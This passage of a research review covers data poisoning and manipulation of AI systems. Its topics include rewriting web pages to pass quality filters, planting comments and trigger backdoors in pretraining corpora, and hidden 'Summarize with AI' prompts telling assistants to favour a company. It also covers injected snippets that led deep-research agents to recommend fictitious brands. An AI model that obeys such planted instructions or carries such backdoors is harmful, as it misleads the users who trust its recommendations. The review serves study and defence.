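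### Rewriting rejected pages in Wikipedia style

If a classifier responds to style, rewriting rejected pages in a different style should get some of them accepted. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random documents from FineWeb. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, and told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from Nemotron-CC.

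| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring documents that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral ratings) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron ratings) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers documents that scored 2 or lower in their original form and reached the usual pass mark of 3 once rewritten. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper gives about 7% in its abstract and 6% in the body, without specifying whether these are percentages of all documents or only of the rejected ones. Which base is used makes little difference, since the filter rejects around nine tenths of FineWeb's text.

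Six per cent is a lot for a filter this strict, since FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If about 9% of documents also passed unaltered, and everyone rewrote their pages this way, the filter would accept about two thirds more documents. At a pass mark of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still accepted about 1% of the rewritten text.

The rewritten versions scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. In one of their examples, someone describes enjoying a cup of chocolate tea. The rewrite added a heading and referred to the writer as "a user", and the score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu rounds up to a passing score. A blog post inviting readers to reply with haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. A lesson on binary code that already scored 4.17 dropped to 4.15.

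Part of the problem seems to come from the ratings used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three human annotators score each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B, a model closely related to the one that produced FineWeb-Edu's ratings. The annotators' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The annotators were master's students, and the sample came from the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages. But Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text.

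### Is a clearer page a better page?

Rewriting a page to raise its score is gaming only if the page gets no better, which depends on what the filter is supposed to measure. FineWeb-Edu's instructions are meant to measure teaching value, but they also award points for coherence and clear writing, so a muddled science page deserves a higher score after someone tidies it up. A pupil learns no more from the rewritten tea review than from the original, so its score should not rise.

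A page could also be judged by how useful it is for training a model. Corpus builders rewrite pages themselves for this reason. Emami Gohari and colleagues report that 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens are machine-written rephrasings of low- and high-quality web documents. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) notes that several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. A publisher who rewrites a dull but accurate page may therefore save the developer some work. Unlike that publisher, earlier projects rephrased documents only after filtering them, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, so the new style did not affect which documents got in.

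Training one model on the newly admitted pages and another on the pages they displace would settle the question. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz show that style alone can get a page past the filter, but they didn't train any models, so their results can't show how much harm this does. The clearest case of gaming is a false page. None of these classifiers checks facts, so an encyclopedic article about an invented shoe brand could score as well as one about a real brand.

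Style also makes it hard to check one classifier against another. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by machine, which a classifier called Propella-1 rated highly. To check that these ratings didn't simply reflect SYNTH's encyclopedic style, SYNTH's creators used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 documents from each of six corpora. SYNTH had the highest average, 2.23. But the rewriting experiment shows that FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gives higher scores to encyclopedic style, so its agreement with Propella-1 is weak evidence that the ratings reflect more than style.

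In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Nordic languages. It ranked French pages much as a classifier trained on French did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. French vocabulary can't explain this agreement. They too could not determine whether the classifiers were picking up on meaning or on formatting that good reference texts share across languages.

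### Do publishers target these filters?

Research on quality filters seems to contain no documented case of a publisher rewriting pages to get past one. Doing so would be easy, since anyone can download FineWeb-Edu's classifier and test drafts against it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker would do this, and they found in a simulation that some planted comments survive filtering.

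Publishers have less reason to game training filters than search rankings. A higher Google ranking brings visitors within days, while a page in a training corpus becomes a tiny part of a model that may come out months later, and its publisher can't easily find out whether it had any effect. The publisher also has to guess which filter a company uses. Still, search marketers already track the link metric that Common Crawl uses to choose pages, so some of them evidently care about getting into training data. Gaming would be hard to spot, because a page rewritten to pass a filter looks like any other tidy page.

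### Machine-written and search-optimised text in crawls

Many publishers now use language models to write or edit their pages for other reasons, and this changes the text that the filters choose from. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

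Detectors of AI text make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used two of them and corrected for their errors. They used pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text, to help measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. Their estimate includes human writing that a model revised, and it leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

The share varies with how well connected a site is in the web's network of links. It was 11.6% on the best-connected domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include many small businesses and personal sites. The two least-connected groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since late 2021.

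Other measurements differ partly because they count different things. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI-written share of new English-language articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. A level share of new pages can still raise the overall share. If half of new pages are machine-written but only a fifth of existing ones are, the overall share will rise towards a half.

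These figures describe the web before filtering, which could raise or lower the share. Some classifiers are trained on machine-written examples of good text. OpenHermes 2.5 is synthetic, and in the classifier that Emami Gohari and colleagues built, 190,000 of the 200,000 positive examples came from a synthetic corpus. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to reject AI text, and it may well score it higher than human writing.

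Direct measurements of search-optimised text in training corpora are harder to find. The closest evidence is an accidental finding from the construction of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, starting with the newest, which deleted about 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. In a 2013 snapshot, the remaining 10% had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text than the deleted part, and a model trained on it performed worse. The researchers judged the contents by eye and didn't estimate how much spam either part contained. Good pages had tended to reappear in later crawls, so the procedure deleted their older copies and left the junk. The team then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

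### The case for filtering anyway

Despite these weaknesses, models trained on filtered text perform better. In Penedo and colleagues' comparison, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Turki and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on Chinese and Spanish text. Compared with using no quality classifier, using their best one raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish.

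To check whether their filters had helped simply by letting in pages that contained the test questions, Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions they could find in the filtered corpus and trained the model again. Its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

The filters may favour text that merely resembles the tests, which is harder to rule out. Most of these benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, many of them about school subjects, and the best filters select schoolbook prose or question-and-answer text. The benefit is less clear for other kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic writing, while the FineWeb model was generally better at predicting broad collections of web text.

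The gains are also averages over everything a filter accepts. If nine accepted pages in ten are good and the tenth is a disguised advertisement, the filter can still be better than no filter. The researchers also tested filters on web text that few people had designed to get past them. For example, the pages in DataComp-LM's text pool were all crawled before 2023, when machine-written text was rare and the best-known quality classifiers weren't yet available to download.

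## Whether planted text reaches a training corpus and changes the model

Most spam gets into a web crawl by accident, because its makers were aiming at search rankings. Poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers have usually studied it by adding the harmful examples to a dataset themselves and measuring the effect. A real attacker first has to get the text into a corpus that someone else collects and filters.

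### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to get planted content into training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The first works on large image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images separately. If a listed domain has expired, whoever buys it can choose what those users download. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

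They bought several lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attempts, such as images that changed after a domain had a new owner. They found a single match in one dataset, a domain squatter who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M.

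Their second method was to time edits to Wikipedia. Many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a false claim that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Many smaller editions were more exposed. The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

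After learning of the problem, the maintainers of six image datasets published cryptographic hashes, which let users reject any image that has changed. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

Neither method reaches most of the text in a modern corpus. Common Crawl distributes saved text, so buying a domain doesn't alter earlier crawls. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 language models.

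### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied a route through the rest of the web: the comment sections where strangers can add text to a page they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training corpus:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first term is the share of pages where an outsider can add text. The second is the chance that the text remains after a program strips out menus and other clutter, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the corpus builder's filters.

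To avoid harming real sites, the researchers worked on saved pages from a December 2025 crawl. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages and replaced them with their own short texts, averaging about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed every filter. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

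The table follows 190,000 attempts through the process.

| Stage | Share that passes | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rules about form | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Graf and colleagues chose a target of 250 documents because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that this many could change the behaviour of models of several sizes.

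The first step, posting the comment, is the least certain. A page that shows comments may require an account, hold new posts for a moderator or block automated posting, and saved pages don't show all of these restrictions. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 accepted posts without an account. If that share applied here, an attacker limited to such pages would need about 820,000 attempts. The later steps depend on Dolma 3's filters, and companies with private filters may keep more or less of the planted text.

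The paper also compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 and concludes that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. That would require a comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, or about 70 million pages in a crawl of 2.1 billion, the size of Common Crawl's for February 2026.

### Tuning a comment against the filter

Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who tests drafts against an open corpus's filters. They had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed. The revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering.

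This may be because the filters judge whole pages. A comment is usually a small part of a page, so whether it passes depends mostly on text that the attacker didn't write. Ordinary comments passed the filters about as often as planted ones (7.2% versus 5.5%). A publisher who controls the whole page can change more of the text that the filters judge, which fits the earlier finding that rewriting entire documents in Wikipedia's style got some of them past FineWeb-Edu's filter.

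### Machine rewriting

Some corpus builders rephrase pages before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for random characters and 1.0% for passages that repeated a question word for word.

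The fourth kind paired a harmful answer with a trigger, a string meant to set off the same behaviour in the trained model. The answer's content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A paraphrasing model keeps a passage's meaning and drops odd strings, so rewriting protects against artificial triggers but does little against a fluent false claim.

### Advertisements

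Graf and colleagues applied the same method to programmatic ads, which ad networks sell by automated auction and place on a page as it loads. An advertiser can use them to put text on a huge number of pages without each site owner's approval, but that text almost never reaches a crawl. In 330,567 saved pages, the researchers found more than a million ad units and no text ads. About 93% of the units were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch the ads.

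Some crawlers run those scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that also ran them. Three quarters of the ad units then held an ad inside a separate frame, which keeps the ad's text out of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

These results don't apply to advertising in general, because the study left out native advertising (ads made to look like a site's own articles), sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that a site sells itself. It excluded them because the site's owner controls them. A paid review of running shoes is part of the page's main text, and a crawler saves it like any other article. Paid articles are therefore more likely than ad auctions to be a source of commercial text in training corpora, though Graf and colleagues didn't estimate how much of it gets in.

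### Brand preferences before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues trained models on known amounts of planted comments to test whether the comments changed the models. They used three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one side, mixed 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing. Each test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in which company they favour. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the version with the planted preference. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

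The team tested each model straight after pretraining, as a base model, and again after instruction tuning, which used clean examples to teach it to answer as an assistant. The table shows how many percentage points higher the scores were than those of unpoisoned models of the same size.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.1% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
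| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the base model's preference for the favoured brand by 11.2 points, but only 2.3 points remained after tuning. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, 2.6 points remained. With only 20 test items for each pair of companies, differences this small may be noise. The planted text in these runs was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, which would make the text harder to filter out, the base models still shifted by about as much, but the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no preference for the planted brand.

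Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, requires a lot of text. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used to measure inclusion. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting that many comments into a corpus would take nearly 8 million attempts, about 40 times the number needed for 250 documents.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found a more lasting effect. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. The models still measurably favored the chosen products after instruction tuning and further training on which answers people preferred. The team didn't test product preferences at lower poisoning rates. The two teams used different tuning data, which may explain why the effect lasted in this study and mostly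 faded in the other.

Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% achievable because 6.5% of Wikipedia would have made up about 0.27% of the corpus they sampled from. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is much smaller, so the same edits would affect only about 0.004% of its documents.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

The figure of 250 comes from experiments on backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly and colleagues planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text.

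The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked in models of every size tested with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made models trained on more text harder to poison.

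HalfLife's estimate of 190,000 attempts combines Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents with the inclusion rate for comments, but those documents were very different from the planted comments. They averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the comments, and much of each was random text that a filter or a paraphrasing model might well remove. The 190,000 should therefore be read as an estimate of how many attempts it takes to get 250 short comments into a corpus, where they may not change the model.

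The number of planted examples may also matter more than their share of the training data for brand preferences, at least before tuning. Graf and colleagues' 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison and their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. The match is looser for some other model sizes, and the paper wasn't designed to test this.

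Backdoors and brand preferences seem to differ more in how well they survive later training. Souly and colleagues didn't instruction-tune the model with their gibberish backdoor. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor persisted after tuning even when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned.

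Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a harmful command when it encounters a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then put the models through three stages of clean training. In the most successful version of the attack, 13% of test prompts set off the behaviour at least once in 32 tries at 600 million parameters, and 93% did at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for brand preferences, with larger models keeping a smaller share of the effect after tuning.

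One possible reason is how much other training text conflicts with the poison. An artificial trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so training on clean text does little to change the model's response to it. A claim that Boeing is better than Airbus competes with all the other training text about the two companies. Instruction tuning then trains the model to answer questions, and may also train it to compare products fairly.

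Another of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They planted a backdoor to make a model comply with harmful requests, and it didn't measurably survive. Clean safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests, so it works against that backdoor much more than against one that produces gibberish.

The tests also measure different things. The gibberish test looks for output that is easy to recognise, while the brand test detects small changes in probability that might never affect a recommendation. A fair comparison would use the same tuning and the same low poisoning rates for both kinds of poison. Zhang and colleagues used the same tuning but lowered the rate only for the gibberish backdoor.

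A backdoor also has to get into the corpus. Graf and colleagues' rewriting test suggests that many artificial triggers would be lost if a developer paraphrased the text. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, which might survive better, but they added it after the corpus had been filtered, so it didn't have to pass that filtering. The models in these studies had at most 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to much larger commercial models.

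### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text in AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network launched in April 2022 and came to cover 49 countries. It republishes content from sources including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

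*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes sites with missing search functions, broken scrolling and obvious mistranslations. It infers from these flaws that the sites are meant for web crawlers, including those that collect training data, rather than people. This doesn't show whether the strategy works.

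In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false narratives from the network 33% of the time. Some coverage took this as proof that training on the network's articles had changed the models. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), for example, reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

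A reader can't tell from a chatbot's answer whether a claim came from training or from a page the chatbot just retrieved. The remedy depends on which it was, because a search provider can drop a site from its results at once, but a developer may have to retrain a model that learned from it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a small audit for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found little evidence that the Pravda network had manipulated the models. According to *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an Al Jazeera opinion piece about the findings, the chatbots made false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them. These figures are much lower than NewsGuard's. The references were concentrated in topics that mainstream outlets covered poorly. The researchers call these gaps data voids and argue that chatbots cite dubious sites there because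 they find little else.

This explains the citations well, but it doesn't rule out that training also had an effect. A model can repeat a claim it learned in training without naming any site. A data void can also affect training, since a model learns about a neglected topic from whatever text exists. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), whose author co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, likewise describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test models with web search switched off and check whether the articles are in the training data. Even then, a model could have learned a claim from the original source that the network copied.

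There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models through training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that point to such an effect. In two of them, commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed phrases from state-coordinated media substantially more often than the models in the paper.

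State media also appears in far larger quantities than most attackers could plant. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in the web crawl data behind FineWeb. They make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. These outlets can influence models without targeting AI training, because in some languages they produce much of the text available to crawl.

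Some developers now filter out this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the Pravda network's domains and others under EU sanctions were removed from the language model's training data. Blocking a list of domains is simple and works even if the articles would pass a quality classifier, but it misses the same claims on unlisted sites.

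## Getting a brand recommended in AI-generated answers

A seller who wants a chatbot to recommend a shoe this month can't wait for planted text to reach a new model through training, so the seller tries to influence the pages the chatbot retrieves to answer questions. Influence through retrieval is also easier to test. If researchers invent a concept, publish a page about it and find a chatbot citing that page two days later, the chatbot must have found it by searching, because its training ended before the concept existed.

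### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search tool for the best running shoes for flat feet. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe the four steps that such tools typically follow. A seller can act at each one:

1. A language model rewrites the question as search queries, which sellers can try to anticipate. According to the search consultant Lily Ray, in Search Engine Journal's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down On Self-Promotional Listicles?*, ChatGPT adds "2026" to some queries to get recent pages, so sellers put the current year in their titles.
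2. A search engine finds candidate pages. The seller's page has to rank here, and the older methods of search spam can help it do so. The seller can also post on a site that already ranks, such as Reddit.
3. A second program scores the candidates for relevance and credibility and keeps the best. The seller can write the page as a direct answer to the question and add signs of authority, such as statistics.
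4. The model writes an answer from the pages that remain and links to some of them. Here the seller needs a sentence that the model can easily reuse. Some sellers also hide instructions to the model.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a page. The answer may use its content without a link, cite it (content and link), list it (a link only) or leave it out. None of these guarantees a recommendation for the seller's brand, since an answer can use facts from the seller's page and still recommend a competitor. The recommendation is worth more than the link, because few people click. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits.

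### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term generative engine optimisation for rewriting a page so that it features more in AI answers. They built a benchmark of queries with relevant sources, rewrote some of the sources in several ways and measured how prominent each one became in the answer. The best rewrites raised a source's visibility by up to 40%. The gains could be larger for lower-ranked pages. Guerra and colleagues cite a gain of up to 115.1%, from the same work, for fifth-ranked pages that added citations.

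Most later research in this field has kept the set of retrieved pages fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). This isolates the effect of the writing but skips the second step, in which most pages drop out. A 40% gain therefore applies to a page the engine has already found, and it assumes that competing pages don't change.

Honest sellers and those who game the system both want more visibility, so their aim doesn't tell them apart. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes rewriting for legitimate visibility from adversarial inputs such as prompt injection, which is planting text that the model will treat as an instruction. By that standard, hidden commands count as gaming, but it's unclear whether well-written lies do.

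A better test is whether the change gives a reader something true and useful. A shoe seller who adds results from a real wear test improves the engine's answers and helps the customer, but invented results would get the seller the same benefit because the engine favors pages with numbers. Guerra and colleagues started with 15 features of web pages and found five that made retrieval and citation more likely: accurate technical terms, an early summary, citations in the text, statistics and safety guidance. Good pages often have all five, but a dishonest seller can easily add them too.

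*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that rewriting pages to suit an engine's preferences outperformed adversarial tactics without making the answers less useful. If that holds on live systems, only the owners of bad pages have much reason to cheat.

### Invented facts on live systems

The best-known live test is a joke by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had published an article on his own little-visited website about the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs, citing a contest in South Dakota. He reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google then told anyone who asked that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist.

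In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the search marketing tool company Ahrefs, made up a luxury paperweight company and spread three false stories about it. Almost every AI tool he tested over two months used some of the false information. He concluded that the most detailed story wins in AI search, even if it is false.

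Liu and colleagues at Fudan University ran a more systematic test on ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and China's Doubao. They first put 120 questions to each platform and collected 17,211 citations. Each platform's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. These sites varied by platform, and the average overlap between two platforms' top-20 lists was equivalent to about seven shared sites.

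Many of the favoured sites let strangers publish. The team tested 22 publishing platforms linked to heavily or widely cited sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18 of them, posts appeared within minutes or without any visible review.

The researchers then posted articles about a concept they had invented. Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles within seven days, the fastest after 24 hours. The researchers had included distinctive names, phrases and numbers as markers to help them recognise their own material in the answers. In the strongest case, markers appeared in 65.7% of later responses.

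The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched pairs of topics with little competition, articles on sites that the platforms often cited appeared sooner than articles on sites they seldom cited. The best result from a seldom-cited site took 20 posts, and a self-hosted WordPress blog had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts. A personal website can work, as Germain's did, perhaps if it already appears in search results.

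Liu and colleagues also paid a commercial service $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The service published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search platform had cited a post, and its answer contained markers that had not appeared before the purchase. This single test shows that such a service can work, but it doesn't show how often. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method can reliably change an arbitrary answer or recommendation. An invented topic is close to the easiest possible target because it has little or no competition, while thousands of pages compete for "best running shoes".

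### How often one page is enough

Guerra and colleagues measured a success rate across 56 data voids. They published one misleading page for each, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always with a citation. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established domains or on new domains that the researchers had manually submitted to search engines, so it was much lower for pages on new domains that search engines had to find on their own. This fits the failure of Liu and colleagues' WordPress blog.

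Sceptical wording made only a small difference, and the choice of chatbot had no large effect. Only 26.8% of the planted content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. A written answer can hide the fact that every source is an obscure blog, which a searcher might notice on an ordinary results page.

All these questions contained the planted terms. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a made-up supplement called Ulvexa. Their test covers a parent who has heard of Ulvexa and asks whether it is safe for children, but not one who asks which supplements are safe for children. A seller who relies on a data void must therefore first get customers to search for the product's name, for instance by praising the product in a parents' forum. A recommendation in response to a general question is worth more but harder to get.

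### Recommendation poisoning

Some companies try to influence the user's AI assistant directly instead of through search results. Microsoft (2026) calls this AI recommendation poisoning. These companies use the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now display. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The visitor expects a summary, but the prompt also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, the instruction may affect its advice weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page.

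Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Computing's *'Summarise with AI' can secretly sway recommendations, researchers warn* reports that the search lasted 60 days, and that other versions hide the instructions in documents, emails or web pages. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant followed the instructions.

The method doesn't depend on search rankings, but each click affects only one person's assistant. It is easier to judge than most optimisation because the user asked for a summary and never agreed to change what the assistant recommends.

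### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

A seller who wants to influence answers to general questions can add a comment to a page that search engines already rank highly. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. They found that different questions on a topic kept leading to the same few pages, many of which anyone could edit or comment on, so running many searches may not protect an agent from one bad source.

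Three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, were tested on 176 questions across 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. In one group of product comparisons, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions.

The attack took place in a simulation. For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that had come up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to the short preview that the agent received, and left the real page untouched. In one example, the added sentence recommended Sol Azteca, a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report duly called it "highly recommended". The overall success rate is a product of two rates:

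P(report names the brand) = P(search returns the page) × P(report names the brand, given that it does)

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fake brand, in those runs | Report named the fake brand, in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract corresponds to the middle column. The abstract describes it as how often reports "cited" the planted content, but the detailed results show that it is how often they named the brand. Reports cited the altered page more often, in 60% to 100% of the runs that retrieved it.

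Of the agents, Co-STORM kept every preview it received, while OmniThink kept only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which screened out some of the planted text. The topic also mattered. When a search returned the altered page, the agents named a fake roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the searches never returned the altered page.

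Some features of the simulation favoured the attacker. The researchers chose target pages using the same questions they later tested, and they assumed that a search engine would show the planted words in its preview. The attack still worked without the second assumption. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, they named the brand in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread. The researchers did not test whether moderators would delete the planted comments before an agent retrieved them. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to fool.

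The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without posting false material on the real web, so they examined the agents' citations instead. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages. OpenAI's Deep Research cited only three such pages in 176 reports, so this method may have little effect on it.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions based on posts in such communities. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

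### Three defences

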